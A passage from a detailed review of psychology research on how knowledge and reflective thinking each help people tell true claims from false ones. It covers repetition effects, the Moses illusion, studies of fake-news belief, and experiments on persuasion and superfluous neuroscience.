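| 3, interest | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| 3, truth | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
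| 4, interest | 2.67 | 2.87 | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| 4, truth | 2.61 | 2.52 | 3.91 | 4.08 |

When participants first rated how interesting claims were, they later judged repeated falsehoods truer than new ones, whether or not they knew the facts. When they first rated how true the claims were, repeated falsehoods seemed truer only if they didn't know the facts. If they did know the facts, they rated repeated falsehoods slightly less true than new ones, but these differences were not statistically reliable.

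Showing that an accuracy focus helps more with known claims, though, requires a significant three-way interaction, meaning that the focus's benefit against repetition differs between known and unknown claims. Finding one significant difference and one nonsignificant difference isn't enough. The interaction was significant in Experiments 3 (p = 0.006) and 4 (p = 0.033) but not in Experiment 2 (p = 0.133). Brashier and colleagues suggest that Experiment 2 didn't find it because it relied on published figures, which only roughly indicate what a particular student knows.

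The samples and effects were both small. The last two experiments had 33 to 46 people in each group, and repetition raised ratings by at most 0.29 points on the scale. Even with that increase, participants rated repeated falsehoods that contradicted a fact they knew at 2.95 on average, still on the "false" side of the midpoint. Knowledge made a far bigger difference than repetition. In Experiment 3, participants rated falsehoods at 2.60 on average when they knew the fact and 3.98 when they didn't.

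The analysis also covers only false claims, so it can't fully separate discernment from general doubt. In Experiment 2, participants who had rated claims for truth called fewer falsehoods true even when the facts were obscure, which looks partly like a response bias. Experiment 3 gives better evidence of discernment, because the accuracy focus lowered ratings of known falsehoods by 0.42 points and of unknown ones by 0.07. This is roughly as expected if the effects of thinking and knowledge multiply. The other two experiments that compared known with unknown claims didn't reliably show this pattern.

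### Whether the prompt works without knowledge

Later evidence complicates the finding that an accuracy focus protects people only when they know the facts. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) made up 120 claims about products with brand names like Yabu and Pulki, so participants couldn't have known whether the claims were true. Repetition made the claims seem truer to the 527 people who only read them at first, but it made no significant difference for the 519 who rated their truth at first.

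Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a claim may store a "true" or "false" tag with it, and sometimes remember the tag later. Their participants made the final judgments after about a minute of arithmetic, when many could probably still remember some of their first answers. The tags seem to fade. In an earlier experiment that Bell and colleagues cite, the illusory truth effect returned after a week even though participants had focused on accuracy. The students in Brashier's fourth experiment were still protected after two days, but only for claims they knew to be false. These results would fit together if people can remember a recent verdict on any claim for a short time, while a stored fact protects them for longer. But this doesn't explain why repetition still affected unknown claims in Brashier's third experiment, where students made the final judgments straight after the first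 ratings.

The wider literature is closer to Bell's result. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations when participants had first done an unrelated task, but only 0.10, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, when they had first rated truth. Experimenters usually choose statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, so much of this reduction probably did not depend on relevant knowledge.

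Other ways of making people less accepting of a claim when they first read it may also work. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that repetition had a much smaller effect when participants first saw the statements as questions. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, conclude that warnings weaken the effect for unknown statements by making people more sceptical at first reading. However, Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings across studies.

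Focusing on accuracy can stop readers from mistaking familiarity for evidence, but resisting repetition in this way doesn't necessarily make them better at telling true claims from false ones. Bell's participants had no facts about Yabu to find, so at best they could stay as uncertain as they were at first. Brashier's students likewise rated unknown falsehoods at about 4, slightly on the "true" side, whichever task they began with.

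### Older adults and paid participants

Some people seem to use what they know without being prompted. *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which younger and older adults saw false statements and were later tested on what they knew. The younger adults showed the illusory truth effect even for claims they could have refuted, while the older adults showed it only where they lacked the knowledge.

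Older people may have a stronger habit of consulting memory. They may also have encountered the same facts so often that the right answer comes to mind automatically, like the well-learned rules at the far end of Stanovich's continuum. Comparing age groups can't easily separate these explanations, because people of different ages differ in both respects and in many others.

Wanting to be right doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from believing false claims. Nieman Lab reported on two experiments in which Nadia Brashier and David Rand offered some of their roughly 1,100 online participants a $1 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct. Participants first rated how interesting 16 statements were, including one that placed Angel Falls in Brazil instead of Venezuela, and then judged 32 statements true or false. The bonus didn't improve accuracy, even when the researchers reminded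 participants of it at every statement in the second experiment. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection benefited no more from the bonus than others did.

One answer in 32 decided the bonus, so each answer was worth about three cents, and a larger reward might have worked. The money may also have come too late, since it gave people a reason to be careful at the final judgment, after they had read the statements without asking whether they were true. Ye and colleagues similarly found that what happens when people first encounter a statement changes the effect more than warnings or extra time at the final judgment.

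### Experts who miss errors in their own field

People can also overlook a falsehood they have never seen before. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reviews the original experiments on this Moses illusion, in which researchers warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer. Participants still gave the tempting answer to 52% of the distorted questions despite knowing the relevant facts. When the researchers turned the questions into true-or-false statements and moved the wrong name to the front, the figure fell to about 27%.

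*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) attributes the illusion to the wrong word being close in meaning to the right one. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom God instructs, but a question about Napoleon's ark would presumably fool hardly anyone. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people also catch more errors when errors are common. Readers who see few mistakes have little reason to check for them.

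These examples might only show that most people don't know the Bible well. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, therefore tested graduate students in biology and history, whose knowledge of their own subject should be firm and easy to recall. The students looked out for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question asked in which American state the forty-niners searched for oil, though they were searching for gold. Students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined. They presumably read those words without comparing them closely enough with what they knew.

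People who miss an error can also repeat it later. A memory researcher's article on Brewminate describes an experiment in which participants took a trivia test two weeks before reading stories that contained false information. They later repeated errors from the stories, and were as likely to repeat an error that contradicted something they had known as one that didn't. Because the test came first, the stories can't have affected the measure of what participants knew.

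### How far trivia can carry the conclusion

The experiments support the view that people need both to have the relevant knowledge and to retrieve it. Participants judged falsehoods much more accurately when they knew the relevant fact, but they didn't always use what they knew. Several kinds of studies show this failure, including ones that used repeated statements, distorted questions and stories, so the finding doesn't depend on the small samples in any one study. The claim that a prompt to check helps only people with the relevant knowledge is less well supported, at least for repeated statements.

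Nearly all of this evidence comes from trivia, which suits experiments because a single fact settles each claim, a quiz can show whether someone knows that fact, and few people care about the answer. Repetition still has some influence when people do care, and it raised belief in climate-sceptical claims even among people who endorsed climate science. But Ye and colleagues found a smaller average effect for news headlines than for standard statements (0.17 versus 0.41 standard deviations). They suggest that headlines may make readers more cautious, and that researchers often didn't select them for ambiguity. Effect sizes measured with trivia may therefore be a poor guide to other material.

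Trivia also makes retrieval easy. A reader who stops to ask whether the leopard is the fastest land animal only has to recall which animal is. In a technical argument, the reader has to work out which statement to doubt and which of the things she knows bears on it. A pharmacist may know that a drug's dose is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram and still miss "5 milligrams per kilogram" in the middle of a page of otherwise correct pharmacology. Asking herself whether the whole argument is true may not bring the right dose to mind, so prompts that work for single sentences may work less well for long arguments, even with readers who know the field.

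## How much each predicts when both are measured

Trivia experiments can show that people need both knowledge and attention, but not how much each contributes when people judge news or science. To study that, researchers mostly give a large group the same true and false claims, measure how well each person tells them apart, and check which other test scores predict the result. The best-known of these studies tested how people think but didn't measure their knowledge.

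### Reflection and fake news

*Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) is a major source of the view that people believe fake news because they don't stop to think. In January 2017, Pennycook and Rand showed 802 online workers 15 true headlines from mainstream news outlets and 15 invented ones taken from the fact-checking site Snopes, all formatted as Facebook posts. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline and later took a seven-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). CRT scores correlated at 0.27 with discernment, defined as ratings of real news minus ratings of fake news. A second study with 2,644 people found a correlation of 0.22. Controlling for age, gender, education and politics lowered these correlations only slightly, to 0.22 and 0.19.

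Correlations of this size are medium to large by the standards of research on individual differences. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variance in discernment scores across people.

The meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues confirms the link across 31 experiments. In their model, average discernment was 1.19 on a scale like that of d', and the CRT had a coefficient of 0.66, probably between 0.52 and 0.81. The coefficient for age was 0.38, and Democrats scored 0.42 higher than Republicans. High CRT scorers also leaned a little more towards answering "false" (a coefficient of −0.19 on response bias).

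Sultan and colleagues analyzed eight factors, none of which was a test of participants' knowledge. They suggest that older people may do better because they have accumulated more knowledge, and the same may be true of reflective people.

Limiting people's time is one way to isolate the effect of thinking at the moment of judgment. Sultan and colleagues gave 378 people six seconds to judge each of 32 headlines and gave another 382 people no time limit. The group with the limit got 69.6% right, compared with 72.7% for the group without one. Time pressure reduced discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from 1.44 to 1.17, but hardly changed response bias.

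However, high CRT scorers kept their lead under a six-second time limit. If they did better only because they reflected longer, the limit should have reduced their advantage. They may instead have known more or had better first impressions. The evidence for this isn't strong, because the limit was mild. People in a pilot study typically took 6.9 seconds without a limit.

Sultan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook in which people first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, then reconsidered with no time limit or second task. Their revised answers were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer of the false headlines.

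In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit. Their 634 participants, mostly students at Chilean universities, judged headlines about COVID-19, half of them while keeping a five-digit number in mind. Remembering the number slowed participants down, but discernment (d') was 2.76 with it and 2.78 without. CRT scores correlated with discernment at 0.18.

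The headlines in that study were easy, and participants accepted only about 9% of the false ones. By late 2023, when the study took place, participants had lived through more than three years of pandemic news, and many probably recognized the false claims at once. People who already know a claim is false need little spare attention to reject it, so the result doesn't show that deliberation is useless for harder claims.

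### How reflective people tell that a headline is unlikely

Pennycook and Rand's most informative result about the role of knowledge comes from comparing headlines instead of people. For each of the 44 political headlines in their two studies, they calculated how strongly CRT scores correlated with believing it. A separate group had rated how likely each headline was to be true. High CRT scorers tended to disbelieve the implausible headlines and believe the plausible ones. The correlation between CRT scores and belief rose with a headline's plausibility (r = 0.80 among supporters of Hillary Clinton and 0.82 among supporters of Donald Trump). Whether a headline favored Democrats or Republicans made no significant difference.

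High scorers therefore made better use of how likely a headline seemed, and weren't just more sceptical than other people. How likely a headline seems to someone depends on their general knowledge. For example, one invented headline reported that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted the authority to remove Trump from office. Someone who knows that American courts can't remove a president will find this absurd as soon as she thinks about it.

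Pennycook and Rand considered whether people with high CRT scores just knew the news better. When they left out headlines that participants had seen before, the correlation between CRT scores and discernment was still 0.24. High scorers therefore probably weren't just remembering the stories, but they may still have had more of the background knowledge that makes a new story look unlikely.

Pennycook and Rand accept that reflection has limits where people lack knowledge. Earlier studies had found that reflective people are more divided than others over climate change, and the two researchers suggest that this may be because even the most reflective members of the public can't make up for their lack of training in climate science. When they think hard about the subject, they don't consider what a climate scientist would.

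Most of the false headlines were implausible and most of the true ones were plausible, so the headlines rarely tested how people judge claims when plausibility doesn't help. A false technical claim may seem as plausible as a true one to someone outside the field. If reflective people rely on plausibility, reflection should help them less with such claims, and might make them more confident in the wrong answer.

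### Political allegiance

Some researchers think that allegiance matters more than reflection. *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues, 2022) tested 2,622 Americans on ten real headlines and ten false ones that a language model had written. It compared the CRT with a numeracy test, a question about political ideology and a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. The questionnaire asks how far people agree with standards of good thinking, such as looking for reasons they might be wrong. Roozenbeek and colleagues treat low scores on it as a sign of myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favor of one's own opinions.

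The table shows how each measure correlated with discernment. The second column gives the estimated correlation if the tests had no random error.

| Measure | Correlation with discernment | After correction for test error |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Conservative ideology | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| Numeracy | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| CRT | 0.15 | 0.22 |

When Roozenbeek and colleagues put all four measures into one model, the CRT was a significant predictor in only one of the eight experimental conditions. Participants in that condition answered "real" or "fake", a response format that many other studies also use. The four correlations in that condition did not differ significantly from one another.

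These results are good evidence that the CRT measures only part of careful thinking. They are weaker evidence that allegiance matters more than thinking, because the best predictor in the table is a measure of how people approach thinking. A person who agrees that she should look for reasons she might be wrong is describing a form of reflection, which the CRT would not detect if she were poor at puzzles.

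The correlation with ideology is also hard to interpret. Sultan and colleagues found a similar gap between the parties, and suggest as one possible explanation that Democrats and Republicans encounter different information. People who have heard more false claims from sources they trust will make more mistakes, even if they aren't trying to protect their side. In that case, the correlation partly reflects what people have learned, including falsehoods.

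Pennycook and Rand found evidence against a version of motivated reflection. This is the idea that reflective people are more inclined than others to accept news that suits their politics and reject news that doesn't. In their studies, reflective Clinton supporters were less likely than other Clinton supporters to believe fake news that favored Democrats. The same was true of Trump supporters and fake news that favored Republicans, though the correlation for them was significant only in the larger study.

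Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, considered the objection that outright fake news is too crude to give partisans much room for excuses. They added misleading headlines about real events, such as one that said only that Trump had said "stupid things" on television and that prosecutors had used them. In two samples totaling 1,973 Americans, reflective people were no more likely than others to accept misleading headlines from their own side. They were better at telling true headlines from false or misleading ones in most comparisons, and worse in none.

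Sultan and colleagues did find motivated reflection in their pooled data. People were more inclined to answer "true" when a headline suited their politics, and this tendency was stronger among high CRT scorers. But the difference was small (0.16) and affected response bias. High scorers were still better at telling true headlines from false ones, whether or not the headlines suited them. In the time-pressure experiment, motivated reflection appeared only in the group with no time limit, which would make sense if people need time to find excuses. However, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

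Studies with large representative samples have failed to find motivated reflection, and Sultan and colleagues advise caution about it. Even if it is real, it may come from prior beliefs rather than a wish to defend one's side. Pennycook and Rand point out that Democrats and Republicans may start with different beliefs about what is plausible. A reflective partisan who checks a headline against what she has read about the other party will often reach the answer her party would like.

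### Studies that also tested knowledge

Most of the news studies can't test these explanations because they didn't measure knowledge. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) did measure it, in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*. On March 12, 2020, they showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would share it. Everyone took a six-item CRT and a 17-question quiz on basic science, which included the false statements that antibiotics kill viruses and that lasers focus sound waves.

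The table covers the participants who judged accuracy. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations belief in the headlines rises or falls when a test score is one standard deviation higher. The last column is the second coefficient minus the first, which measures discernment.

| Test | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | −0.148 | 0.008 | 0.156 |
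| Science quiz | −0.080 | 0.079 | 0.159 |

The two tests predicted discernment almost equally well. People who did well on either test believed fewer false headlines. Those who did well on the CRT believed about as many true headlines as other people, so their better discernment came with a lean towards "false". Those who did well on the quiz also believed more true headlines, so they had hardly any lean. This makes sense because someone who examines a claim may find a reason to doubt it, but she usually needs to know something about the subject to become more confident that a surprising claim is true.

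Pennycook and colleagues estimated the coefficient for each test separately. Some people probably did well on both, so the results don't show how much the quiz would improve the prediction once the CRT score is known. The quiz also tested general science, which is only loosely related to claims about a new virus, so it may understate the value of knowing about the virus itself.

In *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, Greene and Murphy (2020) used a more specific quiz and put it into one model with the CRT. Their 3,746 participants, recruited through an Irish news website, read four true stories about the pandemic and two invented ones. One invented story reported that the chemical that makes chilli peppers hot slows the virus. Participants said whether they remembered the events, took a ten-question quiz on COVID-19 and a seven-item CRT, and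 rated their own knowledge. About 23% reported remembering at least one invented story.

Tested and self-rated knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Each extra correct answer on the quiz was associated with about 9% fewer false memories and slightly more true ones. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable remembered more of the true stories but did not have fewer false memories.

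Each extra correct answer on the CRT was associated with about 8% fewer false memories. Because the two tests had different ranges, their results are easier to compare in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 12% fewer false memories for the quiz and 14% fewer for the CRT. However, high CRT scorers also remembered fewer of the true stories. Greene and Murphy conclude that these participants needed more convincing before they reported any memory. In this study, knowledge improved discernment, while reflection was mostly associated with this response bias.

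Later studies of this kind have given mixed results, and remembering a story isn't the same as believing it. *False memory and COVID-19* (Mangiulli, Battista and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 337 people in which analytic thinking was the only measured factor associated with fewer false memories. But it also describes an Italian study of university students in which those who knew more about COVID-19 had fewer false memories.

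*Cognitive Drivers of Misinformation Belief and Sharing on Social Media* (Chan, Vaccari and Yamamoto, 2026) compared analytic thinking with news literacy, which broadly means understanding how the news media work. Participants in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong judged five true and five false social media posts. Those with more news literacy were better at telling true posts from false ones in all three places, while those who scored higher on analytic thinking were better only in Britain and Hong Kong. News literacy is closer to knowing which sources to trust than to knowing whether a medical claim is right, but the comparison suggests that a small amount of relevant knowledge can predict discernment at least as consistently as a general thinking test.

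### Baseball and world politics

A well-known experiment outside research on news directly compared the effects of knowledge and general skill. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at a Wisconsin school. They chose 64 students who had scored in the top or bottom 30% on both the quiz and a reading comprehension test, with 16 in each of the four combinations. The students read a 625-word account of half an inning of baseball. After each of the account's five parts, they acted out the play with wooden figures and retold it in their own words.

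The table gives the average number of ideas, out of 197, that students included when they retold the passage.

| | Knew a lot about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

In Recht and Leslie's experiment, poor readers who knew a lot about baseball recalled far more than good readers who didn't. High baseball knowledge raised recall by about 64 ideas, and good reading ability raised it by about 19. Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability, and teachers and researchers often cite the experiment as proof that knowledge can make up for poor reading.

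Good readers probably did have an advantage in Recht and Leslie's study, although a much smaller one than students who knew baseball had. Recht and Leslie tested reading ability on eight outcomes at once and, because the overall result was not significant, did not report the outcomes separately. Their published averages and error figures are enough to calculate the effect of reading ability on two of them. The effect on retelling is F(1, 60) = 7.2, which would be significant in a test of that outcome alone (p ≈ 0.01). The effect on acting out the play is F(1, 60) ≈ 9.6 (p ≈ 0.003). Both results call for caution because they were picked from eight outcomes.

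The study's design also favored knowledge. Students could ask for help with hard words, and Recht and Leslie left out poor readers with very weak vocabularies. They also chose only students with high or low scores, which makes differences look larger than they would in an ordinary class. According to *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on the teaching of reading, many people know this small study only from simplified second-hand accounts.

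Good readers gained about as much from knowing baseball as poor readers did. If knowledge and skill multiplied, as thinking and knowledge do in the earlier model of checking an argument, good readers should have gained more. But groups of 16 are too small to rule out a moderate difference in gains. Remembering a passage is also different from finding a false statement in it, because a student can remember a passage without doubting anything she reads.

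Forecasting is closer to judging a disputed claim, because the forecaster has to weigh evidence and can't remember the answer. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 world events over two years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

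Before the tournament, participants spent about two hours taking tests of psychological traits and political knowledge. Cognitive ability, open-mindedness and political knowledge all predicted forecasting accuracy, as did the time people spent on a question before answering and how often they updated their forecasts. In another account of the research, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that better forecasters had more fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and more crystallized intelligence (the ability to draw on what one has already learned).

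Mellers and colleagues illustrate the value of knowledge with the question of whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A forecaster who read that most members were in favor might sensibly expect it to happen soon. One who knew more about the United Nations might realize that permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote. Both could reason equally well from what they knew, but the second would have a fact that changed the conclusion.

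All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and on average they were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general public. A trait tends to predict less when people in a sample differ little on it. The tournament therefore shows that both reasoning and knowledge matter even among well-educated volunteers, but not how much each would matter among people in general.

### Why no single percentage divides the credit

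It would be convenient to say that discernment is, for example, 60% reasoning and 40% knowledge. No such figure exists, even for a single group of people and a single set of claims, because the two overlap. Suppose that scores on a thinking test and a knowledge test each have a correlation of 0.30 with discernment, and a correlation of 0.40 with each other. Either test alone then accounts for 0.30², or 9%, of the variance in discernment. The two together don't account for 18%, because that would count the overlap twice. The formula for the variance they explain together is:

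R² = (r_T² + r_K² − 2 × r_T × r_K × r_TK) / (1 − r_TK²)

Here r_T and r_K are the correlations of thinking and knowledge with discernment, and r_TK is their correlation with each other. With these numbers:

R² = (0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.108 / 0.84 ≈ 12.9%

Adding the thinking test to the knowledge test raises the explained variance from 9% to 12.9%, so about 3.9% is unique to thinking. The same calculation gives 3.9% for knowledge, and the remaining 5.1% is shared. Thinking therefore accounts for about 30% of the explained variance if none of the shared part is attributed to it, and about 70% if all of it is. The correlations can't determine how to divide the shared part, because they are the same in both cases.

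Dividing the shared part of the prediction between thinking and knowledge requires a theory of how the overlap arose. Reflective people may learn more over the years because they read more carefully and notice when they haven't understood something. If that explains the whole overlap, thinking's full correlation of 0.30 can be attributed to thinking, about 0.21 directly and 0.09 through knowledge. Alternatively, people who learn more at school may do better on thinking tests because they have had more practice with arithmetic and logic. If that explains the whole overlap, the full 0.30 for knowledge can be attributed to knowledge, with 0.09 of it coming through better thinking. A third factor, such as general intelligence or good schooling, could also improve both. A survey that measures everyone once can't easily distinguish these explanations.

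Random error in test scores, such as from lucky guesses or misread questions, distorts the division further. The three-item CRT that Roozenbeek and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean no random error, and the science quiz that Pennycook and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.77. The next table applies these reliabilities to the example, keeping the true importance of thinking and knowledge equal.

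| | Unique to thinking | Unique to knowledge | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with no error | 3.9% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| Reliability of 0.58 for thinking and 0.77 for knowledge | 2.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 9.6% |

Knowledge now seems to make a unique contribution more than one and a half times as large as thinking's, but only because the quiz measures knowledge better than the thinking test measures thinking. A longer thinking test and a shorter quiz would have the opposite effect. Error in the discernment score also lowers every correlation with discernment. In the Chilean study, d' from the odd-numbered headlines correlated at only 0.40 with d' from the even-numbered ones. The usual formulas give the full set a reliability of about 0.57, and correcting for this would raise the correlation between CRT scores and discernment from 0.18 to about 0.24.

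The choice of claims matters at least as much. In Greene and Murphy's study, about 6% of readers reported remembering an invented story about chilli peppers, while about 26% reported remembering one that linked the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a firm already notorious for misusing personal data. Readers could dismiss the first story because it sounded unlikely, but they would have needed to know something about the app to dismiss the second. A researcher who used only stories like the first would probably find a larger role for reflection. In *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, Bryanov and Vziatysheva (2021) reviewed 26 articles and warned that the choice of headlines and outcome measures may partly determine the results.

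The choice of questions on the knowledge test has a similar effect. A general science quiz will make knowledge seem less important than a quiz on viruses would, and a quiz on the same facts that appear in the headlines will exaggerate its importance, as the quiz on autism and vaccines did.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing one thing at a time. The accuracy-focus experiments with trivia came close, since they varied how people approached a claim and tested what they knew. A fuller version would teach the relevant facts to a random half of participants, prompt a random half of each group to reflect, and compare the gains from the lesson, the prompt and both together. This would measure how much a particular lesson and a particular prompt can add, which is more useful to a teacher than a percentage. If the effects of thinking and knowledge multiply, though, the prompt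 would help more among people who had just had the lesson, and its effect would differ again for an audience that already knew the facts.

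## Judging an argument in a field one does not know

An argument gives reasons for its conclusion, while a headline or trivia statement gives only a claim. A reader who does not know whether the conclusion is true might still work out whether the reasons support it, so careful thinking can help more with an argument than with a bare claim. How much more depends on which parts of the argument the reader can check without knowing the field.

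### What a careful outsider can check

In the 1980s many doctors accepted an argument like this one about patients who had recently had a heart attack:

*Patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drug flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats in most of these patients. Flecainide therefore lowers their risk of sudden death.*

A reader has to judge whether the premises are true, whether they support the conclusion, and whether the author has left out something that would change the answer. An outsider can do little to check the premises. Even when she accepts true premises, she would probably have accepted false ones just as readily.

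She is better able to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. The author assumes that the extra heartbeats cause the deaths. A badly damaged heart might cause both, in which case suppressing the heartbeats wouldn't save anyone. A reader who has learned that correlation doesn't prove causation can notice this without knowing what flecainide is.

Omissions are harder for an outsider to spot than errors, because there is no sentence to examine. Flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can itself trigger fatal ones. Researchers running a large American trial stopped giving it in 1989, when they found that more patients were dying on flecainide and a similar drug than on a placebo. An outsider could have asked whether the drug had other effects, but she couldn't have answered that from the argument for using it.

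She also can't tell from the gap whether the conclusion is false. A second argument is that people with high blood pressure are more likely to have strokes and diuretics lower blood pressure, so diuretics lower the risk of strokes. It has the same form and the same gap, but trials have confirmed its conclusion. A reader who goes only by the form has to doubt both conclusions equally, which gives her a response bias and no discernment. A cardiologist can tell which conclusion is true because she knows what the trials found.

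| What the reader has to judge | What a careful outsider can do | What takes knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the premises are true | Catch contradictions, bad arithmetic and conflicts with common knowledge | Recognize a plausible falsehood |
| Whether they support the conclusion | Notice circular reasoning, invalid steps and leaps from correlation to cause | Know whether other evidence fills a gap |
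| What the author left out | Ask general questions, such as whether there was a comparison group | Know the missing fact and how much it matters |

Outsiders can do what the middle column lists, but they don't always do it. They may miss an invalid step when they find the conclusion believable, as many people did with arguments like the one about cigarettes.

### Strong arguments and long arguments

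Readers who can't assess an argument's substance may judge it by something easier to see, such as its length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested this with 120 psychology students. The students had two minutes to write down their beliefs about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it. Wood and colleagues counted the items on both lists to measure how much relevant information each student could retrieve.

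One or two weeks later, each student read an invented interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. Some students read strong arguments backed by sources like the *Wall Street Journal*, such as the claim that environmental rules increase unemployment. Others read weak arguments, such as the claim that a nuclear war will leave nobody to enjoy the environment. Each argument had a long version of about 160 words and a short version about half as long, with essentially the same information.

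The students strongly favored preservation at first, averaging 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very favorable) to 15 (very unfavorable). The table shows how many points further the interview moved them when its arguments were strong instead of weak, and when they were long instead of short. These figures are differences between group averages, adjusted for the students' initial opinions.

| Beliefs and actions listed | Strong instead of weak | Long instead of short |
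|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| More than 6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Students who could list a lot about the topic responded to the strength of the arguments and hardly at all to their length. Those who could list little responded to length, and were also persuaded more by weak arguments than by strong ones, though that last difference could be due to chance.

The evidence that the groups differed is fairly weak. Strength had a significant effect in the top group, and length had a significant effect in the bottom group. But the overall tests of whether these effects varied with retrieval were not significant (p < 0.07 for strength and p < 0.17 for length), and a test for a steady trend across the groups was significant only for strength.

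Students who could list little still rated the strong arguments as more valid than the weak ones, at about 10.5 versus about 6.4 on a 15-point scale, nearly as large a gap as in the top group. Their opinions didn't follow these ratings. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students noticed surface signs of quality, such as statistics and respectable sources, but weren't confident enough in them to change their minds.

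The retrieval score is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a student could earn a high score by listing false beliefs. In a pretest, the score correlated at 0.51 with how much students cared about the topic, so some of the effect may come from interest. The effect doesn't seem to reflect a general habit of thinking, though, because students' scores on another topic, psychological research, didn't predict how they responded to the interview.

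### Irrelevant brain science

Technical details can mislead readers more than length does, because they look like part of the argument. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of well-established findings in psychology. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, was circular.

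Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This addition doesn't explain why people overestimate what others know. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. Adding the brain science made circular explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. It also made good explanations less satisfying to experts.

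Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, criticized this design because the brain science made the explanations longer and came in the middle, where it may have hidden the circularity. They moved it to the end and ran four experiments with 385 students. The brain science still raised ratings of both good and circular explanations. It raised them more than equally irrelevant sentences from social science or other natural sciences did, so length can't explain the whole effect.

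Adding a brain picture to the text made almost no difference. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) had likewise been unable, after ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, to build on an earlier finding that such pictures make a text more credible.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also tested whether analytic thinking protects people. Their students took the three-item CRT and judged whether the conclusions of short logical arguments followed. The next table gives the differences in ratings on a seven-point scale and then the correlations with CRT scores. The first two experiments compare brain science with no added text, and the last two compare it with other natural science.

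| Experiment | Good minus circular | Gain from brain science | CRT and telling good from circular | CRT and gain from brain science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (91 students) | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 (90 students) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 3 (96 students) | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 4 (108 students) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The correlations in the last column are all slightly positive, but they would be negative if reflection protected people from irrelevant brain science. High scorers on the logic tests were not reliably protected either, with one exception among many comparisons. But high scorers on the CRT were somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones in two of the experiments, and high scorers on everyday logic problems were better in three.

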